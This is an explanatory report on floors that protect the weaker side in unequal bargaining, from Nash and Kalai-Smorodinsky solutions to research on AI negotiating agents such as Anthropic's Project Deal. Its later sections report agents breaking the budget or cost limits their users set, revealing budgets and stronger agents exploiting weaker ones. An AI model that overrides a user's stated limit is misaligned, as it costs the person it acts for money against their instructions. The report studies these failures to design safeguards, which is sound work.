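# Protecting the weaker side in unequal bargaining: minimum outcomes, fair-deal benchmarks and what to do when one side is outclassed

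## Bargaining between unequal parties and four kinds of floor

Bargaining is how two or more parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. House sales, wage talks, tariff negotiations and out-of-court settlements are all examples. Most involve a range of terms that every side would prefer to no agreement, and within that range any gain for one side is a loss for the other. A party with more skill, better information or more computing power can often move the terms in its own favour, sometimes so far that the other side would have done better to walk away. This old problem has taken a new form now that people send AI agents to negotiate for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where the AI company's models haggled over real belongings on people's behalf, people represented by a stronger model got better outcomes.

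The weaker party may be a person, a firm or an AI agent acting for either. The protocol is the agreed set of rules for making offers, checking them and turning them into a deal. It can protect the weaker party by setting a floor, an outcome below which that party cannot fall. At least four reference points are used to define the floor, and each gives a different result for the same sale.

### The terms, and a sale at 63

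Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These limits are their reservation prices. Slides for a negotiation course on MIT OpenCourseWare derive the reservation price from a party's best alternative. If a neighbour has already offered the seller 60, her reservation price is 60, because a new deal at that price is exactly as good for her as walking away. The amount she originally paid for the bicycle and the amount she hopes to get don't affect her reservation price.

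The gap between the two limits, here 40, is the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models as hagglers, calculates each side's share in the standard way. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so the two gains add up to 40 whatever the price. If a skilled buyer gets the price down to 63, the seller gains 3 and the buyer gains 37.

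If the talks fail, each side gets its disagreement payoff, and together these payoffs form the disagreement point. Both payoffs are zero if gains are measured from the reservation prices. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that any one party can bring about disagreement alone, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent. A party that understands its position should therefore never accept less than its disagreement payoff, a condition economists call individual rationality. In the bicycle sale, the disagreement point is also the no-interaction baseline, which is what each side would have had if the two had never met. Threats can make the disagreement point differ from this baseline.

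A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal when no such change remains. Moving from no sale to a sale at 63 is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 63 to 80 is not, because it makes the buyer worse off. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, notes that neither Pareto optimality nor individual rationality implies the other. Selling the bicycle at 55 is Pareto optimal, since any change would hurt someone, but it is not individually rational, because the seller ends up 5 worse off than if they had kept the bicycle. No sale at all is individually rational but not Pareto optimal, because the parties miss out on a joint gain of 40.

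### Where equals would settle

Both conditions together still allow every price from 60 to 100, so reservation prices alone do not determine the price. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that at any point in the range at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and if both know the limits, the other side knows this too.

The best-known way to pick a single point comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumes two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill", and then lays down conditions that a solution should meet. In modern terms there are four:

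- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same. Nash says that this condition expresses equality of bargaining skill.
- Changing the units in which one party's satisfaction is counted does not change the deal.
- If some options disappear and the chosen one remains, the choice stands.

The only rule that meets all four is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. For the bicycle, that means maximising (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). The product is 111 at a price of 63 and 300 at 70, and it peaks at 400 at a price of 80, where each side gains 20. Nash likewise concluded that both sides get the same money profit in any bargain where money measures their satisfaction.

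Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of such a rule. Nash meant it as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, but it can also be read as a prescription, the advice a good arbitrator would give. The distinction matters when the bargainers are unequal. A price of 80 is wrong as a prediction of what the skilled buyer will pay, but it may still be the fair price.

Economists who want to keep the Nash solution as a forecast usually drop its symmetry condition. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, studied the resulting weighted Nash solutions, in which each side's gain carries an exponent that represents its bargaining power. With weight *w* for the seller and 1 − *w* for the buyer, the rule maximises (*p* − 60)^*w* × (100 − *p*)^(1 − *w*), and the solution is *p* = 60 + 40*w*. Equal weights give 80 again, and a seller's weight of 0.075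 gives 63. Because every price in the range fits some weight, the weighted solution is useful for describing a capability gap but is a poor standard for judging one. An arbitrator who estimated the weights from how well each side bargains would approve 63 as the correct price.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps symmetry and replaces the fourth condition. Its rule gives each side the same fraction of the most that side could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. In the bicycle sale each side could gain at most 40, so the rule requires (*p* − 60)/40 = (100 − *p*)/40, and the price is again 80.

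The argument for the replacement concerns what happens when opportunities grow. Suppose two parties' possible gains are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and any mixture of these with one another or with no deal. The Nash solution gives each party 0.75. Now add the option (1, 0.7). For every level of gain to the first party, the second can now have at least as much as before and often more, yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party's gain drops to 0.7. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both parties' gains rise to about 0.77. This may well matter to someone designing a safeguard for a weaker party, because a benchmark that can fall when that party's prospects improve is awkward to defend.

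The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree in simple sales for money but give different results when one side dislikes risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country joining the European Union that bargains over the tariff it may keep, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each side's satisfaction changes in proportion to the tariff, both rules set it at one half. If the candidate country becomes risk-averse (its satisfaction grows with the square root of the tariff), the tariff falls to 0.33 under the Nash rule and 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Both rules give less to the party that is more afraid of ending up with nothing. That party will often be the weaker one, so neither rule is as neutral between strong and weak as the word "symmetry" suggests.

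Fairness standards also give different prices when the buyer's value is private. Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, look for a fair price to post in advance when the good is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer does best at a price of 0, with an expected gain of 0.5, and the seller does best at a price of 0.5, with an expected gain of 0.25. A price of 0.2 meets the Kalai-Smorodinsky condition because it gives each side the same share, 64%, of its best expected gain: 0.32 for the buyer and 0.16 for the seller. A price of 0.25 maximizes the product of the expected gains, and a price of one third makes them equal.

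Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to both rules as standards for an arbitrator. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible item, both rules rank tossing a coin above giving the item to either person, but nobody who evaluates gambles by their expected value can rank a gamble above both of its prizes. Peitler proposes instead to scale each side's gains so that its best possible gain is 1, then choose the outcome with the largest total. This can't single out a price in a sale like the bicycle's, because the scaled gains add up to 1 at every price from 60 to 100, including 63.

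### A small share, or a deal worse than none

The seller who gets 63 for her bicycle is 3 better off than if she had walked away, but she has only 7.5% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measure the tilt of a deal as the seller's gain minus the buyer's, divided by the surplus. An even split scores 0, and this sale scores −0.85. A seller who accepts 55 has a different problem, because the deal leaves her 5 worse off than no deal.

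The MIT slides call the second mistake agreement bias and give three causes: people get absorbed and forget their limit, they feel a long conversation should end in a deal, or the other side persuades them to move the limit without telling them anything new. In each case the seller goes wrong by her own standards, and checking against her own limit would catch the error.

No such check helps the seller at 63, who may have made no error. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. If the seller can see the bet, her choice is $16,000 or nothing, so it is sensible to take the money. A bicycle buyer who could bind himself to 63 would leave his seller in the same position.

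Schelling argues that intelligence, skill in debate and wealth are not universal advantages in bargaining, because a sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. A capability gap should therefore be estimated from results, not simply from which side is cleverer. Floors can work by the same logic. If the buyer knows that the seller's agent has no authority to go below 75, the agent's lack of freedom is worth money to the seller. But the floor also carries the risk that Schelling attaches to all commitments. If the buyer has bound himself to pay no more than 70, there is no sale, and both lose.

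### Four floors on the same sale

The no-deal floor is set at the disagreement point, so the seller must get at least 60 and the buyer must pay no more than 100. This floor rules out the sale at 55 but allows the one at 63.

The no-protocol floor sets each side's minimum at what it would have got had the two bargained without the protocol. Suppose those talks would fail half the time and otherwise end at a price of 70, where the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30. Their expected gains are then 5 and 15. A protocol that always closes the sale must give the seller at least 65 and charge the buyer at most 85 so that neither side loses by using it.

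A third party can instead compute or choose a fair-deal benchmark and judge the deal against it. When both reservation prices are known, the equal split is 80, which is the price given by both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. Strictly enforcing that price leaves the parties nothing to negotiate, but the third party can also use it just to measure the shortfall, which is 17 for a seller who got 63.

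A price band allows bargaining only within set limits. With limits of 75 and 85, each side is sure of at least 15 if a sale takes place, and bargaining skill affects only how the remaining 10 is split.

| Floor | Prices allowed | Seller's smallest gain from a sale | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-deal | 60 to 100 | 0 | Each side's own reservation price |
| No-protocol | 65 to 85 | 5 | How talks without the protocol would have gone |
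| Fair-deal benchmark | 80 | 20 | Both reservation prices |
| Price band | 75 to 85 | 15 | A defensible range for the price |

The no-protocol floor is the least familiar of the four. If talks without the protocol fail with probability *f*, the two sides together expect 40(1 − *f*). A protocol that always closes a deal produces 40. The difference, 40*f*, is the most that can be divided between the two sides without leaving either worse off than it would be without the protocol. It is also the width of the permitted range. When *f* is one half, the range runs from 65 to 85, a width of 20.

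The worse the weaker party would have done on its own, the lower this floor is. If the unassisted talks had closed at 63 rather than 70, still half the time, the permitted range would run from 61.5 to 81.5. The floor also protects the seller only on average. In the half of cases where talks would have reached 70, a seller who now receives 65 has lost 5. Safe Pareto improvements meet a stricter standard, because they are commitments that leave every party at least as well off however the original game would have been played.

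The room available in practice depends on how often worthwhile deals collapse, and the evidence suggests that they do so rather often. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) estimates from eBay's records of offers and counter-offers that, for the median product, 37% of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. At that rate the bicycle sale would have about 15 to share out. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) examined some 265,000 bargaining sequences between professionals at wholesale used-car auctions and found that 17–24% of negotiations failed although the buyer valued the car more. The lost deals were worth 12–23% of the available gains, or roughly 5 to 9 on a surplus of 40. This is the better measure for sizing a floor because it counts the value of the lost deals as well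 as their number.

No protocol can be sure of recovering all of that. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap and each side knows only its own, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile trade while giving both sides reason to be truthful and needing no outside subsidy. The protocol that "always closes" is therefore an idealisation. But Larsen's estimates suggest that the theorem explains little of the loss in the used-car market. Private information by itself costs about $9–59 per negotiation, while for cars sold by dealers actual bargaining falls $377–1,123 short of the best scheme possible given that private information. Larsen acknowledges that some of this shortfall may be impossible to recover, because the theoretical best scheme may be too complicated for traders to follow and assumes that everyone knows how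 values are distributed.

If trade at 70 were certain without the protocol, the seller's baseline gain would be 10 and the buyer's 30, which together use up the whole surplus of 40. Any higher price would leave the buyer worse off than without the protocol, and any lower price would do the same to the seller, so only 70 meets the floor. A no-protocol floor allows a range of prices only where the protocol creates value, whether by completing deals that would otherwise have failed or in some other way. If it saved each side 2 in time and trouble, for instance, prices from 68 to 72 would meet the floor. The benchmark of 80 would still leave this buyer 8 worse off, and even the bottom of the 75–85 band would leave him 3 worse off. He has no reason to join such a protocol voluntarily, so a seller who wants more than 72 from him needs a law, or a marketplace he cannot do without, to make him accept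 the protocol's terms.

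## What weaker AI negotiators lose

How much a floor helps the weaker party depends on what that party would get without one. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure this for AI agents by having stronger and weaker language models bargain with each other. The side with the weaker model usually does worse, but the size of the loss varies a lot with the game, whether the weaker model is buying or selling, and whether the study measures prices, profits or shares of the surplus.

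*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways people's access to agents can differ: whether they have one, how good it is, and how many they can run. The bargaining experiments are mostly about how good the agent is.

### The cost of a weaker model in a real market

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude, the company's model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers went into their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat system, without asking the employees for approval.

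Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants exchanged goods in person to honour its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. Because Haiku was assigned at random, differences between Haiku and Opus users are unlikely to reflect what people owned or how well they briefed their agents.

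Anthropic compared prices for the same item when different models bought or sold it. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so a Haiku user lost about 12–13% of that on each deal. For 44 items that Haiku sold in one mixed market and Opus sold in the other, the gap was $3.64. All three estimates are statistically significant. Some individual gaps were much larger. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

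The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides used Opus. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, probably because the two groups of deals involved different items. Anthropic adds that even the item-by-item estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

Haiku users also completed 2.07 fewer deals on average than Opus users, a large gap in a market where the typical participant took part in five or six. Items listed by Opus were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Missed deals matter for the design of floors because a minimum price doesn't help a seller whose agent fails to find or close a deal.

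The published effects are in dollars, so on their own they don't show how the surplus was split. For the seller of a $20 item, a loss of $2.68 would be more than a quarter of a $10 surplus but less than a tenth of a $30 surplus.

### Half a discount, or most of a margin

The choice of unit matters even more in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulates consumer purchases of electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated, and only the buyer knew the budget. Nine models played both roles against one another across 50 products, with five budgets for each product and at most 30 rounds per negotiation.

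To measure the effect of mismatched models, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones, then compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 negotiated on both sides.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Average payment against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
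| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Paying 2% too much costs a buyer using either of the two weakest models half the discount that a strong agent would have won. Sellers' profits also fall by more than the reported percentages, which Zhu and colleagues describe as lost profit but which are percentages of the price paid. For example, a dealer who paid 80 for an item and whose agent sells it for 86 instead of 100 loses 14% of his revenue and 70% of his profit. Over the full set of games, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling, largely because GPT-3.5 closed many deals at very thin margins.

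Sellers lost more than buyers, possibly in part because both sides could see the retail price. Two strong agents settled about 6% below it, so a buyer who won no discount would pay only about 6.5% more than that baseline. A seller could be pushed much further, down to the wholesale cost. The retail price may therefore have been a rough ceiling for the weaker buyer, and the 2% figure may not apply to markets without a posted price. The comparison also excludes failed negotiations, and it mostly reflects very expensive goods, since the average payment was about $1.4 million.

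Larger models also tended to do better against others in the same family. When six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, negotiated with one another, the larger ones tended to get bigger discounts as buyers and give smaller ones as sellers.

### Deals the user had ruled out

Weak agents also agreed to prices that their users had forbidden. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents to reject any price above the budget and seller agents to reject any price below cost. The lowest budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so no price could satisfy both sides and the agents should have walked away. Some closed the deal anyway. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. As sellers, the same three models went below cost in 7.9%, 5.8% and 0.5% of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes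 one such case, in which a buyer had $500 for an iPhone that retailed at $1,000 and the agent paid $900.

These deals are worse than no deal, like the bicycle sold at 55. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) likewise found that weaker models accept loss-making supply contracts far more often. But models that haggle well don't always stick to their limits. OpenAI's o3, the best haggler that Zhu and colleagues tested, broke the budget in 2.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 0.4%, but closed relatively few deals.

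Some losses stayed within the user's limits, so checking the deals against those limits would not have caught them. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several of the weaker buyer agents sometimes paid more than the list price. Often the seller had asked for the budget early in the conversation, the buyer had revealed it, and the seller had then pitched its offers at that number. Even when they didn't overpay, agents with generous budgets haggled less, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results.

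### A larger total and a smaller share

A stronger opponent may take more from a weaker negotiator, but it may also be better at finding deals that help both sides. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, tested for both effects in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The games were dividing items, bargaining over a treaty, and participatory budgeting (deciding together which projects to fund). Capability was measured by each model's rating on LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbot answers. As capability rose, the players' joint gains rose, and so did the amount that stronger agents extracted from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of the models then at the frontier.

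Whether the weaker party gains or loses depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two equally clumsy agents close the bicycle sale three times in four. The expected surplus is 30 out of a possible 40, and an even split gives each side 15. If the buyer switches to an agent that always closes, the total rises to 40, and the seller gains as long as she keeps more than 37.5% of it. A 45% share gives her 18, but a 30% share gives her only 12, which is 3 less than before even though every sale now closes. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement.

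Results were more stable across capability gaps in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. This may be because treaties bundle several issues that the parties weigh differently, so a capable agent can do well by conceding points that matter more to the other side. When both sides want the same items, one side can gain only what the other gives up. But in a Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), the signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and diplomatic accords, where exploitation is measured as departure from the Nash solution. Both findings could hold if stronger agents took more than a fair share in treaty talks but the amount depended less on the exact gap. The treaty format would then make the weaker side's loss more predictable without making it small.

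More capability doesn't always mean a bigger share. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that under intense competition, results stop rising steadily with capability. Letting a model use more computation to reason before it answers doesn't reliably improve its bargaining either, so a weaker party can't count on closing the gap by paying for more of it.

### Strong as a seller, weak as a buyer

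A model's bargaining strength may also depend on its role. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their sales game, the seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 60, and each model played 20 games against every opponent in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-best results as a seller but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although general benchmarks place it close to GPT-4.1, which bargained much better.

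The most lopsided result comes from a multi-round ultimatum game, in which a proposer starts with a pot of 100 and needs the responder's consent to divide it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and GPT-4.1 mini responded, Gemini kept 83.35 on average. Being the proposer explains some of that, but not all, because Gemini also kept noticeably more than other models did as proposers. Gemini had a similar advantage when it moved first in a resource-exchange game.

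Ríos and colleagues connect these gaps with anchoring, in which the first offer pulls the final price toward it. When models played against copies of themselves, the opening offer and the final price were strongly correlated, at 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers rescaled both numbers by the same pair of reservation prices, which produces some correlation on its own. Stronger evidence is that sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same round number, such as 50. Project Deal gives an example of how a low opening can cost a seller money. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and bidders pushed it up to $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35.

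A model's maker can matter as much as its general capability. Liang and Xu found that the most capable Qwen model they tested was the weakest seller against other companies' models. A protocol that used only general benchmark scores to decide which side to protect would therefore sometimes protect the wrong one.

### Asking for a tougher agent

Telling an agent to bargain harder, as people might if they suspect it is weak, made no detectable difference in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics were no more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because participants chose their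 own instructions, and people who ask for a tough agent may differ from others in what they own and want.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) addressed that weakness by deliberately varying the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. The company then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

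Other evidence suggests that instructions matter when people put more work into them. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by entrants from over 40 countries. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that so many counterparts walked away from an agent built to win by ruthless tactics that it struggled to gain much for itself, while warm agents consistently did better. The overall winner had instructions to prepare thoroughly, for instance by working out its walk-away threshold in advance. The two sets of results are compatible if asking an agent to be tough, which is all most consumers would do, adds little and giving it a worked-out strategy adds more.

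### How large the loss is in real commerce

Studies have now established fairly well that a capability gap between negotiators changes the split. Project Deal found this effect with random assignment and real goods, and separate teams found it in simulations with different models and games. How much people lose from it in ordinary commerce is still unknown. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reasonably calls the evidence of losses for ill-equipped agents "early".

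Project Deal's participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading with colleagues. One told Claude it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and companies that profit from each sale would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak agent. The simulations are harsher, but they are also artificial because the two agents have only each other to deal with. Real shoppers can often leave for another seller, and real sellers have reputations to protect, so competition might shrink the losses.

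Newer models have since replaced most of the ones in these tests, so the figures are dated. The problem remains, because the split depends on the gap in ability between the two agents, and both can improve without closing it.

Project Deal included no market in which people haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether Haiku users did worse than they would have done alone. They may well have done better. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* makes the related point that agents could create a new kind of inequality while reducing older ones, such as the power that online platforms have over their users. A floor set at the no-protocol baseline requires a comparison with how users would have done on their own. A Haiku user who gets $2.68 less than an Opus user has a weaker claim to compensation if the item would otherwise have gone unsold.

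### Losses that people don't notice

In Project Deal, Haiku users got worse terms and seemed not to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide unfairness if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, because deals tilted against Haiku buyers would cancel out deals tilted against Haiku sellers. But satisfaction also differed little between the two groups. Opus users were only 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a gap of half a point.

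Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and the survey asked them to rank the bundles of goods they had bought and sold. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split close to what chance might produce. These people could see all their results side by side, but someone in an ordinary market sees only one and has to guess what a better agent would have achieved.

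Complaints are a poor safeguard because the weaker side may not know it has lost anything. The seller who gets 63 for her bicycle sees a price above her limit of 60. She doesn't know that the buyer would have paid 100, and the buyer's agent has good reason not to tell her. Even when people are suspicious, a loss of two or three dollars per deal would rarely justify a dispute, but a merchant whose agent wins that amount from each of a million customers gains two or three million dollars. Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that it would help if firms were more open about their use of AI. The seller might then suspect a gap, but she still wouldn't know how much she had lost on this sale.

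Competition between agent providers fails to protect users for a similar reason. It works only if badly served users leave, and people who are about as satisfied with a weak agent as with a strong one have little reason to switch. Anthropic could detect the loss because it had records of the same items selling under different models. An individual user can't make that comparison, but a marketplace operator or a regulator could make it across many deals.

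Budget breaches are easier to spot. The man who wanted to spend $500 on a phone will notice a bill for $900, and he can point to a clear instruction when he complains. But his agent has already agreed to the price by then, so he has to persuade the seller or a court to undo the sale.

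## Blocking deals that are worse than no deal

The phone buyer would have had nothing to dispute if something had checked the price before his agent's acceptance became binding. Such a check is the simplest floor a protocol can have. It compares every proposed deal with the weaker party's disagreement payoff and blocks any deal worth less to that party, so it enforces individual rationality from outside the model.

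### From a stated limit to a binding deal

For the bicycle seller, the check would work as follows:

1. The seller states her limit, 60, and the protocol stores it where her agent cannot change it.
2. Her agent negotiates with the buyer's agent.
3. Whenever her agent tries to make or accept an offer at a price *p*, ordinary code outside the language model calculates *p* − 60.
4. If the result is zero or more, the code sends the message on, and a deal at that price can become binding. If the result is negative, the code returns the message to her agent and the buyer's side never sees it.

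The code has to check offers as well as acceptances, because a buyer can turn a careless offer of 55 into a deal by accepting it. The agent must also be unable to change the limit, or a persuasive opponent could talk it into doing so.

The check has to distinguish offers from other conversation. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, point out that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. In their simulator, agents can make, accept or reject an offer only by calling a function in a fixed format, and they send ordinary messages through a separate function. Code can then check every offer without interpreting the conversation.

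Extracting deals from plain text is error-prone. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, used a keyword search to detect agreements. They read three negotiations that the search had marked as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. In the third, an agent had added the word "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer. A fixed format can still leave ambiguity. Liang and Xu found four supply contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered a unit price instead of the total payment, and a check on the buyer's side would have wrongly shown those contracts to be bargains.

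### Limits that exist only in the prompt

Developers can instead write the limit into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to respect it. Bergemann and colleagues tested this with a strongly worded prompt that called the limit hard, prohibited losing deals and told the model to calculate its gain before deciding. Five leading models of 2025 played both buyer and seller, against one another and against themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal had to break at least one limit.

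When a worthwhile deal existed, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When none existed, buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4%, but some sellers did so more often against OpenAI's o3. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Their averages across all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly one fifth of those rates, so both models seem to have kept their limits against the other four. A developer who tested either model only against weaker negotiators would have concluded that the prompt was enough to enforce the limit. Code that compares the price with the limit gives the same result against any opponent.

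Newer models do better. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, in which each model negotiates 1,800 times against a simulated opponent that follows fixed rules. Seven of the 13 models had no critical violations, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest rates were 2.06% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 1.33% for GLM-5.1. These rates may overstate how often models broke their limits, because critical violations also include invalid moves and prices outside the permitted range.

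Each model also faced 600 negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. Only Qwen3.6-Plus closed any of them, and it closed just one (0.17%). But the simulated opponent never agrees to a price beyond its own limit, so a seller that went below its limit could still avoid a bad deal because the buyer's limit was even lower. GLM-5.1 did breach its limit in these negotiations, although it won the largest share of the surplus in the worthwhile deals it closed.

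Training can make a model more likely to accept a losing deal. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, against GPT-4.1. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model sold below its limit in 4% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. After both stages, it did so in 6.5% of negotiations with o3-mini, which it had not faced in training. The researchers attribute the increase after imitation to how outcomes were rewarded. Walking away and accepting a losing deal both scored zero, while a good deal scored more, so the model learned to close deals.

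They suggest an explicit penalty for deals that are worse than no deal, which might well help. But teaching a model to hold out can also make it miss good deals. The larger model closed 97.3% of worthwhile sales to GPT-4.1 before imitation training and 49.3% after. A check in code blocks bad deals without making the agent more reluctant to close good ones.

### When the deal is harder to value

In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the two sides agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Each unit costs the seller 30, so the seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*. The buyer can't judge a deal just by comparing two prices, because it also has to forecast its sales. It resells at 60 a unit to an uncertain demand *D*, so its expected profit is 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*, where E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units it can expect to sell.

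Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80 units. It can expect to sell only about 76, because demand will sometimes fall short of 80 and the buyer can never sell more than it ordered. Its expected revenue is about 4,560, so it would lose about 140 on average by paying 4,700. A model that assumed all 80 units would sell would calculate a profit of 100 and accept the deal.

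Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated such contracts against copies of themselves, with instructions to reject any loss. The three flagship models never accepted any losing contracts, and the three mid-tier models accepted them in 0.6% of negotiations. The rate was 19.2% for the three weakest models, and most of their losing contracts came from two that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are also the oldest models in the test. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

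These deals accounted for only 0.56 of the 4.56 percentage points by which the models fell short of the maximum joint surplus. Joint surplus barely changes when one side's loss is the other side's gain, so an overseer has to check each party's profit separately.

GPT-4o-mini's record suggests that the hard part of avoiding bad deals is valuing them. It had no critical violations in Zhang and colleagues' main test, where it only had to compare prices. In a commercial version of TERMS-Bench, it also had to allow for resale value, fulfilment costs and overheads, and 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. Difficulty with valuation can't explain every failure, though, because Qwen2.5-14B accepted payments below cost in 10% of its negotiations as a seller, where checking a payment against cost takes one multiplication.

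A check for contracts like these needs the profit formula and a demand forecast as well as the limit. Liang and Xu consider automated profit verification for both parties essential with the weakest models and lighter monitoring enough for the rest. GPT-4.1's record against o3 is a good reason to keep the check for stronger models too, since it takes almost no computation. It is less clear what a weak agent would do after a block, because Liang and Xu deliberately left such safeguards out to see how the models behaved unaided. The agent might find a better price, repeat the same bad offer or give up on a deal that was available.

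### Steering recommendations and screening messages

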